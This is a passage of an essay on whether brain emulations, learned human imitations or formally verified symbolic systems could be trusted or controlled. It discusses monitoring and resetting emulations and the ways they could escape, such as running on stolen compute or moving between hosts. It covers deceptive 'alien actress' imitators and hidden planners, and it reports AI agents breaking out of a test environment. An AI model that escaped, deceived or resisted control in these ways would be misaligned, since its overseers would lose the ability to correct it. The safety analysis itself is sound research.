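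The essay concludes that aligned AI is the only solution to the problem of emulations, and not the other way round. That conclusion is too strong if emulations stay close to human speed and ability, because ordinary institutions then have some chance of restraining them. It is much more convincing for an emulation that has become a superintelligence, which is the case that matters here.

### How could people control an emulation?

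Because an emulation is software, its operators could test it in ways that are impossible with a human employee. Salamon describes restarting the same person from the beginning to test them repeatedly, then placing them in carefully limited roles. The operators would save the emulation's state, run a copy in a situation that tempted it to misbehave, and record what it did. They could repeat this with small variations as often as they liked.

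Suppose a thousand copies faced a temptation and none gave in. The testers could then be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate in situations of that kind was below 0.3 percent. That is better evidence than any employer has about a job applicant, but a 0.3 percent failure rate would still mean 3,000 failures in a million real decisions.

The calculation also assumes that the copies behave during the test as they would outside it. A volunteer who gave informed consent would have learned about the tests before the scan, and every copy would wake up remembering this. A copy might then behave well only because it suspected a test. The testers could avoid this by hiding the plan from the volunteer, but then the consent would not be informed.

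Operators could correct drift directly by restoring the emulation to an earlier state, but this would erase everything it had learned since then. A research group that did this every month would lose a month's understanding each time. Operators could also keep a copy from the first day and run it from time to time to judge what its successors were doing. In a sense, this would bring back the original person, whom the scan destroyed. But the copy could struggle to judge the work of a successor with centuries more experience, much as people would struggle to judge a superintelligence.

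Emulations could also monitor each other. Copies of one person would understand each other well, but they would tend to make the same mistakes and might sympathise with each other's reasons for breaking a rule. Emulations of different people would monitor each other better, which supports the mixed team that Feygin and colleagues propose. *3. Uploading* argues that such arrangements are unlikely to work once some minds are much cleverer than others, and calls for an aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest emulation to enforce the law. But anyone who had that AI would already have a trustworthy superintelligence and wouldn't need an emulation to get one.

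Every method of controlling an emulation depends on computer security. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could reliably prevent others from stealing computing time, and much more destabilising if they couldn't. An emulation that could run itself on stolen computers would escape every reset, and a thief who copied one could run it without any safeguards. Eckersley and Sandberg think open research and open software would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, but perhaps more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour openness, but the AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 are a reason to be less optimistic about the security that openness relies on.

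### What control would do to an emulated person

Bradley and Saad wrote Emma's story to show that many safety measures would be serious wrongs if done to a human. They list ten wrongs, seven of which correspond closely to particular forms of control.

| What OpenMind does to Emma | Why | The wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Makes her believe she has escaped | To see what she does when nobody seems able to stop her | Deception |
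| Puts her through bereavement, betrayal and exclusion | To check that her goals survive hardship | Infliction of suffering |
| Deletes copies | To get rid of unaligned versions | Destruction |
| Rewrites her beliefs and goals | To remove unwanted ones | Brainwashing |
| Monitors her behaviour and thoughts | To catch plans early | Surveillance |
| Keeps her in sealed virtual environments | To prevent escape | Confinement |
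| Limits her abilities | To stop her from becoming dangerous | Stunting |

The other three are creating her for use while foreseeing the harm, exploiting her labour, and denying her any say in the rules she lives under.

OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good on balance, especially if it gives her plenty of pleasure to make up for the tests. Bradley and Saad answer that a good deed doesn't generally cancel a wrong, citing the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of stealing $1,000 from a colleague after helping her get a raise. Compensation also can't pass from one copy to another, so a happy Emma who works for customers does nothing for an earlier Emma whom OpenMind deleted.

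The company might also say that a less scrupulous rival would do worse. Bradley and Saad point out that if every company reasons this way, they create the race they all fear. Bradley and Saad don't claim that such treatment could never be justified. A commenter under *3. Uploading* calls the idea of editing and controlling a human-like mind dystopian, but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it. That position is hard to dismiss in a real emergency, but a company with a product to sell would have a strong incentive to conclude that it faced one.

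Doubts about whether an emulation is conscious do not remove the moral concern about testing it. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to put the chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's below 1 percent. Her copies undergo about 10 billion subjective years of testing, which at 1 percent is equivalent in expectation to 100 million years of testing someone who certainly has such interests. A real project might involve far less. Emma needed so much testing and correction partly because she began as an incoherent average, so testing an accurate copy of one person should raise less moral concern.

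Such a copy would also have a better claim to have consented. OpenMind can't get Emma's consent to the process that forms her mind, because nobody exists to ask until that process is well under way. A copy of a volunteer remembers agreeing and still has the reasons for it. But people can normally withdraw from an experiment, and Feygin and colleagues ask whether a contract that the original signed would bind the emulation, and whether it would be ethical to end an emulation that stops cooperating. The copy's consent means little unless it can withdraw, but if it does, the operators may lose a system they spent billions on and must still decide what happens to it.

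### A claim not to be controlled

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, explains why good intentions would not be enough to protect an emulation. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if they need something to flourish that only the other can provide and is free to withhold. An emulation depends in this way on whoever runs its computer, much as a small child depends on its parents, except that the emulation has an adult mind and may never become independent.

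Chomanski compares making an emulation to accepting a genie's offer to bring a child into the world with a device in its body that only you control and that can change its personality or kill it. Accepting would be fine if everyone always acted justly, but wrong in a world of cruel people. He argues that in the real world, whether it is acceptable depends on institutions, and he prefers several competing ones to a single central authority. An emulation that could get computing power from many independent hosts would be much less vulnerable to any one of them.

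An emulation that could move to another host would be protected from abuse, but it would also be much harder to stop, because it could leave if its operators tried to shut it down. The same conflict between protection and control applies to milder limits. Slowing an emulation down is one of the gentlest ways to limit it, but a Gizmodo article on Sandberg's work raises the question of whether an emulation would have a right to live in real time.

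This conflict is built into the proposal. The reason to trust an emulation is that it has the original's conscience, memories and attachments, and those are also the best reasons to think it is a person. Builders could try to make an emulation with no claim to freedom by removing its self-respect or its wish to live, but the original's record would then be weak evidence of how the emulation would behave.

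Harsh control could also make emulations less trustworthy. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to break out, even if it began with warm feelings towards its original. *3. Uploading* notes that people who expected to become slaves wouldn't volunteer, except perhaps to avoid death. The builders would then have to choose from people who were desperate, reckless or planning to escape.

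Human institutions offer a partial compromise. Judges and heads of state accept audits, financial disclosure and limited terms, and we don't think this wrongs them, because they chose the job and can leave it. An emulation could accept monitoring at work on similar terms, with some privacy outside it and a promise that its operators would pause and store it instead of deleting it. *3. Uploading* also suggests giving an original and all their copies a single shared vote, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

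These terms suit an emulation of roughly human ability. They rely on the people in charge being able to notice when the emulation breaks them and remove it from its job, which becomes less likely as it grows more capable. The emulation might also see being paused as little different from death if it doubted that anyone would restart it. A superintelligent emulation would therefore have to give up power voluntarily, even though it could probably keep that power and might believe, perhaps correctly, that it would use it better than we would.

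## Could a person be imitated without scanning the brain?

A learned imitation would avoid the fatal scan. Its builders would train a model on a person until it reasoned as that person would, then run it for longer than anyone can think, or run many copies. The person would still be alive to review the model's decisions and point out the wrong ones.

Imitating a person without a brain scan is difficult because little of a person can be observed from the outside. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of their language model trained on a diary, which invents a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. At a generous estimate of ten bits a word, a diary of a million words holds 10 million bits of information. The writer's brain has about 170 trillion synapses, so the diary supplies one bit for every 17 million of them. An imitation doesn't need to get every synapse right, and much of what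 a brain contains is common to everyone. But the model has to guess anything particular to the writer that the diary doesn't record.

Some people already try something like the diary method. A commenter under *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes "sideloading", in which a group of friends gives an existing language model a very long prompt about a person. The commenter calls the results surprisingly good for the effort, but gives no measurements. The post's author doubts that even training an existing model further would produce a copy that behaves like the person in new situations, and expects prompting to do worse.

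### Learning from a living brain

The author's own plan is to train a new network on one person. The network predicts what the person will do next from their circumstances at each moment and detailed data from their brain and body. Fresh brain data makes this too easy, because the network only has to detect which action the brain has just chosen. A recording from a tenth of a second before a keystroke might show the finger starting to move.

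The trainers therefore make the brain data gradually older. If the data is five seconds old, the network has to predict how an intention becomes an action. If it is a day old, the network needs something like the person's beliefs and habits. The trainers hope that simulating how the person thinks will be the easiest way to keep predicting them.

The proposal requires training a network from scratch rather than starting from a large pretrained model. Such a network probably won't end up much cleverer than the person it copies, even if the other precautions fall short, so the builders should be able to try several times. But it has to learn everything from one person. A volunteer who speaks 16,000 words a day would produce about 29 million in five years, whereas large language models train on trillions.

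The brain data would have to make up for this, and nobody can yet record a living human brain in enough detail. Using older data may also be harder than it sounds. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on worm data that could predict brain activity only about 20 seconds ahead. A person's choices may be easier to predict than their neural activity, but a day is much further ahead than 20 seconds.

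The network must also imitate the person's ability to learn, because a copy with fixed parameters would have the same defect as an emulation with frozen synapses. The author argues that running a copy safely for a long time requires a good theory of how networks that keep learning behave in new situations, and is trying to develop one but reports little progress.

### Keeping the rest of the world out

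In a note added to the top of the post, the author says the biggest obstacle is ensuring that the network doesn't need to predict anything except the person. Suppose the volunteer is writing an email when a friend phones with bad news. If the latest brain data is ten minutes old, the network can't predict her next sentence unless it receives the call as an input or predicts the call itself. To predict the call, it would have to model her friend, and in other cases the news or the stock market. Training would then produce a model of the world, including her, that could be far more capable than she is.

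The inputs therefore have to include everything outside her that affects what she does. The author thinks this would require a very carefully constructed environment and doesn't know how hard that would be to arrange. The more closely the builders control what she sees and hears, the fewer kinds of situations the network can learn from, which is a problem because an overseer of superintelligence would face some very unusual ones.

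One commenter suggests the opposite approach, in which an AI would model the whole world, including people, and its builders would then extract the part that represents the volunteer. They could update that part as she changed and ask it about things she had never seen. But they would have to find that part in a model that nobody wrote by hand, and by then they would already have built a very powerful predictor. The author considers this approach harder than imitation, though perhaps necessary at a later stage.

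### An actress playing the part

The main objection to the plan comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that predicting a person can take more intelligence than being that person. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a list on the internet that shows the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves, so an entry might read 3233, 53, 61. The writer only had to choose 53 and 61 and multiply them, but a network that predicts the list from left to right has to factor 3233. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can choose and multiply them in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product.

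Similarly, trainers score an imitator of a person by the probability it gave to what the person actually did. Suppose a perfect simulation of the person would write the sentence they actually wrote once in a million runs. A single run produces some sentence the person might have written, but estimating the probability of the actual one takes many millions of runs or a cleverer method. Training rewards the cleverer method. The result might be what the 2025 post calls an "alien actress", a system more intelligent than the person that works out what the person would do and imitates it. Accurate imitation in training would then be no assurance that the system would continue to imitate the person afterwards.

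The post's author accepts the argument but doubts that it is fatal. It is unclear whether the actress would want anything in the long term beyond accurate predictions. Simulating the person is also enough to predict them if the network's inputs fully determine what the person does next, because one run of the simulation then gives the answer. Rich brain data nearly meets that condition, so the actress should have no advantage over a plain simulation.

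This reply works best at the start of training. Each time the trainers make the brain data older, some uncertainty returns, and being cleverer than the person becomes an advantage again. The plan seems to depend on the network already simulating the person by then, and on further training not changing that. The author considers this a fairly conventional machine-learning problem. A commenter replies that networks are notoriously unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and reports hearing of little progress on this.

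Although extra intelligence would help an imitator, the objection also doesn't show that training will produce it, particularly in a modest network trained on only one person's data. A language model that can't factor large numbers is slightly less accurate on lists of primes but imitates everything else just as well.

### Would a good imitation be safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are more confident than the post's author that imitation is safe. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would let humanity die out. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, so training an AI to imitate humans steers it away from that outcome.

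Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that imitators would be dangerous, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking control of it. In one, the network contains a planner with its own goals, which imitates people perfectly during training so that nobody changes it, then acts on its goals after release. They reply first that the planner's choices have only ever affected a short calculation inside a computer, so it has no reason to believe that its choices affect a lasting world outside. Second, some other part of the network must be working out what a human would do, so the planner's only job during training is to pass that answer on, which requires no planning. Further training would therefore tend to break the planner down and put its parameters to better use. They admit that this second reply is not conclusive.

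Their basic argument is much stronger for an imitator with ordinary human opportunities than for a superintelligence. Nobody has seized total control of humanity, but since nobody has been able to, history doesn't show what people would do if they could. If a person would seize control given the chance, a perfect imitation of that person would too.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a mathematical guarantee for a more cautious imitator. The imitator considers several candidate models of the person. For each possible action, it uses the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives, and it assigns the remaining probability to asking the person. Suppose three plausible candidates give a 50, 40 and 30 percent chance that the person sends an email, and the only alternative is to wait. The imitator sends the email 30 percent of the time, waits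 50 percent of the time, and asks the person the remaining 20 percent of the time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit. This matters because a single early mistake can completely change what happens afterward. They also prove that the imitator's questions to the person quickly become rarer.

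A superintelligence built this way would often have to wait for a person who thinks at human speed. The imitator queries the person most often when the candidates disagree, which will mostly be in unfamiliar situations, and a superintelligence would meet many of those. The exact method also requires too much computation to run, so any real version would be an approximation.

### Does alignment require a model of the person?

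The 2025 post suggests that imitation may be unavoidable. The milder version of the claim is that building an agent smarter than a person and aligned with them is very difficult in practice unless the agent is built, openly or not, around an emulation of that person. The stronger version is that a *perfectly* aligned successor has to be an emulation. The post treats this as plausible but offers no airtight argument for or against it.

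Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what a person wants by watching and interacting with her, shows how the claim might work. The AI doesn't need to know how she bends her wrist when flossing. But if it has a hundred robot bodies and a great variety of tasks, it will constantly face choices she has never considered, and it will need an ever better model of her to predict her preferences. The author expects that model to grow into a full emulation. Alignment would then be an indirect form of uploading, and the program would have to accept correction in the meantime because its copy of her was unfinished.

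It seems right that if somebody's values are about as complicated as their mind, as the author believes, no short description will capture them. But the author allows that a completely selfless altruist might be well served by other altruists who are nothing like copies of that person. One commenter points out that any powerful system would model the people it deals with, whether or not it was on their side. The author replies that what matters is whether the system uses the model as a core part of its own decisions. Control also requires less than alignment in this sense, because a system could let people stop it without knowing much about what they want from life.

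*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes defining an AI's goal using a model of a person that the AI would never need to run. The definition's two main ingredients are H, a mathematical description of one human brain, and T, an imaginary computer with unlimited power. An exhaustive search would find H by looking for a model that explains that person's brain scans. H uses T for as long as it likes, perhaps creating a pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues, and eventually outputs a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. H could use T to study the AI and output a high number if it approved of what the AI did.

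No real computer could carry out this process, so the AI would have to reason about its likely result. People can do this to some extent. For example, we can be fairly sure that a thoughtful person with unlimited time would not approve of torture. A commenter under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the idea, responds with a variation that replaces the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from them that nobody can reverse in practice. The definition still picks out the same person, but the AI can learn nothing about them from it. An exact definition of a goal may therefore be useless to the AI meant to pursue it.

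Christiano had suggested that an AI unable to work out the result could borrow the understanding that people have of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubts that either would work. To borrow that understanding, the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and people don't know how to define torture formally enough to answer its questions. Others worry that before the AI understood the goal, it might seize computing power with no way to know that this was wrong. Christiano himself doesn't consider the proposal an adequate solution, but he thinks its merit is that it is precise enough for people to make definite objections.

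### Getting beyond the person

Once an imitation works, its builders can give it more computing power and let it think for longer. The 2025 post predicts that this will produce a modest superintelligence, but one that improves more slowly than the usual approach of pretraining a huge model and then training it with rewards. The plan therefore looks much better if people pause the riskier kinds of AI while the imitations do alignment research at, say, a hundred times human speed.

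Without a pause, builders would be tempted to combine the two approaches by training the imitation with rewards and subtracting a penalty whenever it strayed from what the person would do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, find that this kind of penalty can fail because the builders have to measure straying against a prediction of the person. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the predictor has seen nothing like the situation and gives the action a probability of one in a thousand. The standard penalty for taking it would be infinite if measured against the real person, but measured against the prediction it is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9, which a large enough reward outweighs.

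With *Cognitive Emulation*, the AI company Conjecture aims to build systems that reason in human-like ways and whose limits people can predict, rather than to copy a particular person. It treats full alignment as a later step. Conjecture has withheld most of the technical details because it thinks other developers are racing to build the most powerful AI they can. Its website describes assembling systems from components, with language models used sparingly and trained for specific, predictable tasks. People would trust such a system because they knew what each part could do, rather than because of anyone's good character.

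## How would a verifiable symbolic superintelligence work?

Formal verification requires more than Conjecture's knowledge of what each part can do, because the proof has to cover the whole program. A machine much simpler than a superintelligence can show how such a proof works.

### Proving that a tank never overflows

A tank can hold 100 units of water. At every step, a controller's program reads the level and adds at most 5 units, and only if the reading is 90 or less. The specification requires the level never to exceed 100. The world model assumes that the reading equals the true level and that water enters only through the controller's valve, though it may leave at any time.

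An engineer can prove by induction that a level starting at or below 95 never exceeds 95:

1. The level is at most 95 at the start, by assumption.
2. Suppose it is at most 95 before some step. If it is 90 or less, the controller adds at most 5, and 90 + 5 = 95. If it is above 90, the controller adds nothing. Either way, the level is at most 95 after the step.
3. The level is therefore at most 95 after the first step, hence also after the second, and so on for ever.

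The proof covers every starting level up to 95, every pattern of water use and any number of steps. It relies on an invariant, a claim that stays true from one step to the next. Here the invariant is "the level is at most 95". Checking an invariant is often easy, but finding a suitable one for a large program can be very hard.

A controller that never added any water would also satisfy the specification, so engineers who wanted a useful tank would need a second requirement, such as that the controller adds water whenever the level is 90 or less. They would also have to change the program, because its rule "at most 5" allows zero.

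### Three designs

A person wrote the tank's controller by hand. A verifiable superintelligence might get its programs in three ways, and the proof would be about something different in each case.

People could write the entire mind as explicit rules, with a store of facts, procedures for drawing conclusions and a planner that chooses actions. The proof would then be about the mind itself and cover everything it could do. The nearest existing technique is reactive synthesis. An engineer supplies a model of the environment and a logical specification, and an algorithm constructs a controller that satisfies the specification in that model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes such controllers as correct by design, but describes the method as impractical for open-ended environments because the algorithm needs an explicit, finite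 model and has to explore its states exhaustively. A model with 300 facts that can each be true or false has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Induction can avoid listing the states, as it did for the tank, but only once somebody has found an invariant.

A rule-based superintelligence would have to learn, so its rules would change after the proof was finished. Its builders could prove that the learning procedure never produces a rule that leads to a violation. They could also make every action pass through a piece of code that no new rule can alter, and prove that this code blocks violations.

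Alternatively, developers could train a network and extract its skills into readable programs. Suppose a network learned by trial and error to run the tank. Researchers might find that its thousands of parameters amount to "add 5 if the reading is 90 or less". They would write this as a short program, prove the program safe and discard the network. The proof would apply to the program, not the network, so it would hold even if the researchers had misunderstood the network, though the program might then run the tank less well. An incomplete specification is a bigger worry, because the program could copy bad behavior from the network that the specification doesn't rule out.

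In a more modest design, people use an AI's programs and plans only if each one comes with a valid proof, but nobody verifies or understands the AI itself. This hardly counts as a symbolic superintelligence, because the superintelligent part is a trained network and only its output is symbolic. The design is also safe only if the AI has no other way to affect the world. Checking submitted answers would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they got out of their test environment.

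Tegmark and Omohundro combine extraction with proof-checking of an untrusted AI's work. Their plan relies on a technique from the 1990s.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee published the idea of proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), two years before Necula's thesis. They wanted an operating-system kernel to be able to run small programs from untrusted sources. Such programs run fastest inside the kernel, where a bad instruction can overwrite the system's own data. One common protection is to add safety checks that run with the program, but these slow it down. A cryptographic signature adds less overhead but shows only where a program came from, and Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that even trusted people make mistakes and may act maliciously.

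Proof-carrying code gives the difficult work to the program's author:

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, which defines exactly what a program may do and which axioms a proof may use.
2. A standard procedure converts the author's program into a logical statement, working backwards from the last instruction to the first. If the statement is true, the program cannot break the policy.
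3. The author proves the statement and sends the program and the proof together.
4. The kernel derives the statement again from the program it received and checks that the proof establishes that statement. If it does, the kernel runs the program without further checks.

In an example from Necula and Lee, the kernel keeps a table whose entries each have a tag and a data word. A program may read both parts of its own entry, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero and otherwise writes. The main part of the resulting statement is "if the tag is not zero, writing is allowed", which follows directly from the policy. Without the test, the statement becomes "writing is allowed", which nobody can prove from the policy.

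The same procedure protects against tampering. Altering the program on its way to the kernel usually changes the statement to be proved, so the old proof is no longer valid. If the proof is still valid, the altered program is also safe.

Programs that contain loops need an invariant, as the tank did. In the version that Necula describes, the program's author supplies the invariant, and the procedure generates the claims that someone has to prove. The invariant must hold when the loop begins, each pass through the loop must preserve it, and it must imply the required result when the loop ends.

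Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. The kernel had to check each proof only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran faster than filters that used other safety methods. Finding a proof took about 5 to 10 seconds, according to Lee (1996), and sometimes a programmer had to supply a fact about arithmetic. Even in this easy case, with no loops and a policy mainly about memory, a proof took thousands of times longer to find than to check. The policy also didn't require the filters to choose the right messages, so a filter that threw away every message would have passed.

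### Why a small checker can test a cleverer author

In a formal proof, every line is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines. One such rule permits the line "B" after the lines "A" and "if A then B". The checker only has to compare symbols to see whether each line is allowed, regardless of how the author thought of it.

Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics. One Metamath checker is 300 lines of Python and can check any proof from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length. Finding a proof is harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If a proof requires 40 choices between two options, there are about a trillion candidates. Splitting the proof at a halfway statement leaves two searches of about a million candidates each, but somebody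 has to think of a good halfway statement first.

A cleverer author is better at finding proofs but has no more influence over the checker, which only checks whether the lines follow the rules. The author could still look for a bug in the checker or a contradiction in the axioms. Standard logic allows anyone to prove anything from a contradiction, including that a dangerous program is safe. The checker needs to be small so that people can examine its few hundred lines very carefully, and so that several teams can write their own versions and compare the results.

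Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. Similarly, in proof assistants of the HOL family, which help people construct formal proofs, only a small core of the software can create theorems. If that core is correct, a bug elsewhere may block a valid proof but can't produce a false theorem.

A rejected program may be safe, because its author may have failed to find a proof. Similarly, the Linux kernel analyses small programs that users ask it to run, without requiring a proof, and rejects many safe ones because its analysis isn't sophisticated enough. Anyone who required proofs from a superintelligence would also have to give up useful proposals that came without them, and would be tempted to make exceptions.

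### From a trained network to a proved program

Tegmark and Omohundro would start by training a network, because networks are unusually good at learning. Small changes to a network's parameters have small effects on its performance, so an algorithm can improve them gradually. Changing one character of an ordinary program often breaks it, so a computer has to search through separate candidates instead. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks have this advantage only while they are learning, and that once a network has found a good method, an ordinary program could carry it out at least as efficiently.

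Extracting a readable program from a neural network is plausible if the network's method is short enough to write down. But if the network's skill consists of millions of small regularities, an equivalent program might be as long and unreadable as the network. It is not yet known whether extraction can work on highly capable networks.

Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to carry out the next stage, extracting the method. A system could write down its own knowledge as code, much as physicists can state the law by which objects fall even though their brains are opaque. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence to do this, and by then it might be too late for safety. Alternatively, a second AI with full access to the first one's parameters could work out the method from them. To measure progress, they suggest training networks on data from known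 programs, such as a sorting algorithm, and testing whether an AI can recover the program from the network.

The extracted method then has to become a program with a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain in charge of the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out. They would begin with requirements that are easy to state precisely, such as "nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials", rather than "don't harm humans".

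AI would also search for the proof, often while writing the program. Good programmers have an argument for why each part of their code works, and the AI would turn such arguments into formal proofs. It could build large programs from a library of smaller ones that already have proofs. The proof for the seL4 kernel took enormous human effort. Tools such as Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, automate part of the work but still need hints from programmers, including invariants. The plan requires AI to do nearly all of this work quickly.

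Finally, the program would run only on hardware that checked its proof and refused to run anything without one. The operating system could record which programs had passed, so each would need checking only once. The chips would also detect tampering and erase their cryptographic keys if somebody tried to open them.

The same approach could apply to other machines. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who design a virus with AI, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and spread the virus with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before acting, so the attack could fail at any of these points.

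Hardware could also give people a direct way to stop an AI. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest chips that work only while they receive a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. If the tokens expire quickly, whoever issues them can shut down every AI that depends on them by withholding new ones. "The chip stops within an hour of its last token" is a much simpler specification than "the AI does no harm", and it doesn't depend on the AI's goals. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose separate hardware-enforced rules for correcting a system. These would set who may change the other rules and how, and might require a vote.

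This approach works only on hardware that checks for a safety proof before it runs a program. Ordinary AI chips don't do this, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard. They propose securing nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains. This last stage of the plan would require a great deal of political agreement as well as engineering.

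Another difficulty is that extracting the programs and finding the proofs may require a very capable AI. Developers would then need a powerful system they can't trust before they could build a verifiable one. Until the verifiable system was ready, they would have to confine the untrusted one and require a proof for every output they used.

### World model, specification and verifier

Necula and Lee could prove properties of packet filters using a simplified mathematical description of one type of processor. They left out its timing and interrupts, which didn't matter for their policy. A proof that an AI won't cause a flood or an epidemic has to rely on a description of far more of the world. In 2024, a group of researchers including Tegmark, Omohundro, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine a world model, a specification and a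 verifier. The verifier provides a proof, open to inspection, that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so the system can still fail if that model is wrong. Suppose the tank's sensor reads 8 units too low. If the true level is 93, the sensor shows 85, and the controller adds 5. The true level is now 98, but the sensor shows 90, so the controller adds another 5 and the tank overflows at 103. The proof is still valid and the controller has followed its program exactly, but the world model incorrectly equates the sensor reading with the true level.

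Engineers can make the proof less fragile by assuming less about the sensor's accuracy. If the reading may be up to *e* units too low, the controller may add water at any true level up to 90 + *e*, so the level can reach 95 + *e*. The tank holds 100 units, so it won't overflow as long as the error is at most 5. To allow for an error of 8, the engineers could lower the threshold from 90 to 87, because 87 + 8 + 5 = 100. They can therefore learn from the proof how accurate the sensor has to be, which they could not learn from a long series of successful tests. But the proof covers only the kinds of error they included in the model.

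The specification determines how much of the world the model has to describe. To prove that a DNA synthesiser never makes a sequence on a banned list, engineers need a model of the machine. To prove that its products are harmless to people, as Tegmark and Omohundro want, engineers also need a mathematical model of human biology, and no existing model is close to adequate.

Nobody could write a detailed model of the whole world by hand, so researchers would like AI systems to learn one. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that must eventually deliver a package while always avoiding collisions. The robot has learned its model mostly in the main corridor and has rarely used a shortcut where forklifts drive. Because it has not yet met the forklifts, its model predicts that the shortcut is safe. Delgrange wants learned models to include estimates of their own error, so that a verifier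 can mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

Delgrange also proposes that a language model could write world models as programs in a formal language. Verification software would check these programs against their specifications and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise them. This is a research agenda, and he acknowledges that it remains difficult. Verification can show that a plan is safe in a learned model, but only observation can show whether the model is true, for example whether the warehouse it describes has forklifts.

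### How certain is the guarantee?

A guarantee may hold with certainty within its world model, or it may only put an upper bound on the probability of failure. Different guarantees for the tank rely on different assumptions.

| Guarantee | Result for the tank | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Certain in one world model | The level never exceeds 95 | The sensor is exactly right |
| Certain in a whole set of world models | The level never exceeds 100 | The sensor reads at most 5 units too low |
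| Proved limit on a probability | The chance of an overflow is at most one in a million per day | Two sensors have known failure rates and fail independently |
| Statistical estimate | A sensor's daily failure rate is below 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence | Future days will be like the 1,000 days of testing, which produced no failures |

In safe policy improvement, as Delgrange describes it, an agent keeps every world model consistent with its data and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement in all of them. This protects against choosing the wrong model from the set, but existing methods need a lot of data and don't work in large, complex environments.

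To meet the one-in-a-million limit, the engineers install two sensors and have the controller use the higher reading. Suppose each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of reading more than 5 units too low. The tank can overflow only if both do so on the same day, which has a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000. Over ten years, the chance of an overflow is at most about 0.4 percent. With only one sensor, the chance of a dangerous reading on at least one day in that period would be 97 percent.

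This calculation fails if both sensors come from the same faulty batch, because they may then go wrong together. It also fails if somebody tampers with them, because the failure rates cover only accidents. Tegmark and Omohundro want systems to compare several sensors because an attacker could alter the images from a single camera, but a capable attacker, such as a superintelligence that wanted the tank to overflow, might alter the readings from all of them.

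Tegmark and Omohundro want better ways to prove that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below set limits. World models of people or economies would almost certainly need these methods. The limits would have to be extremely low for a system that acts often. If each action had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a system that took a million actions a day would cause about one disaster a day.

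## Can symbolic systems be made capable enough?

A proof about a system is useful only if the system can do useful work. Of the three designs for a verifiable superintelligence, one gets its rules from people, another from a trained network, and the third from an untrusted AI that supplies proofs with them. Researchers spent decades on hand-written rules, and few now expect them to produce a superintelligence.

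### Writing the rules by hand

MYCIN, a program from Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using about 600 rules that its builders had gathered from doctors. In a blind test on ten cases of meningitis, specialists found 65 percent of its recommendations acceptable, and none of the five Stanford faculty members who took the same test scored higher. Hand-written rules could therefore match experts on a narrow problem.

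They failed outside that problem, often absurdly. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to say that a program for skin diseases would diagnose measles if given a description of his rusty car. Adding rules was slow because experts often can't explain how they reach a judgement and each new rule may conflict with old ones.

Lenat's remedy was to write down common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a collection of statements such as "a person who dies stays dead", with software to reason from them. He first thought a few hundred thousand rules might be enough. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc had tens of millions of statements and had taken roughly 2,000 person-years of work. He had hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough to learn the rest by reading, but it never replaced its human authors.

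The common sense that Cyc needed turned out to have no clear limit. Cyc had a rule that people contain no electrical parts, and when it processed a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor, it asked whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. Statements also contradict each other across contexts (for example, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire), so Cyc's builders divided it into thousands of small theories that only had to be consistent internally. Reasoning over so many statements was also slow. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Gary Marcus, 2023) describes more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules that the team added to speed it up.

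Lenat and Marcus still thought Cyc had an advantage over language models, because it can show every step from its premises to its conclusion. This helps anyone who wants to audit a single answer. It helps less with predicting the whole system, because nobody can foresee what tens of millions of statements will imply together, even if each one is readable.

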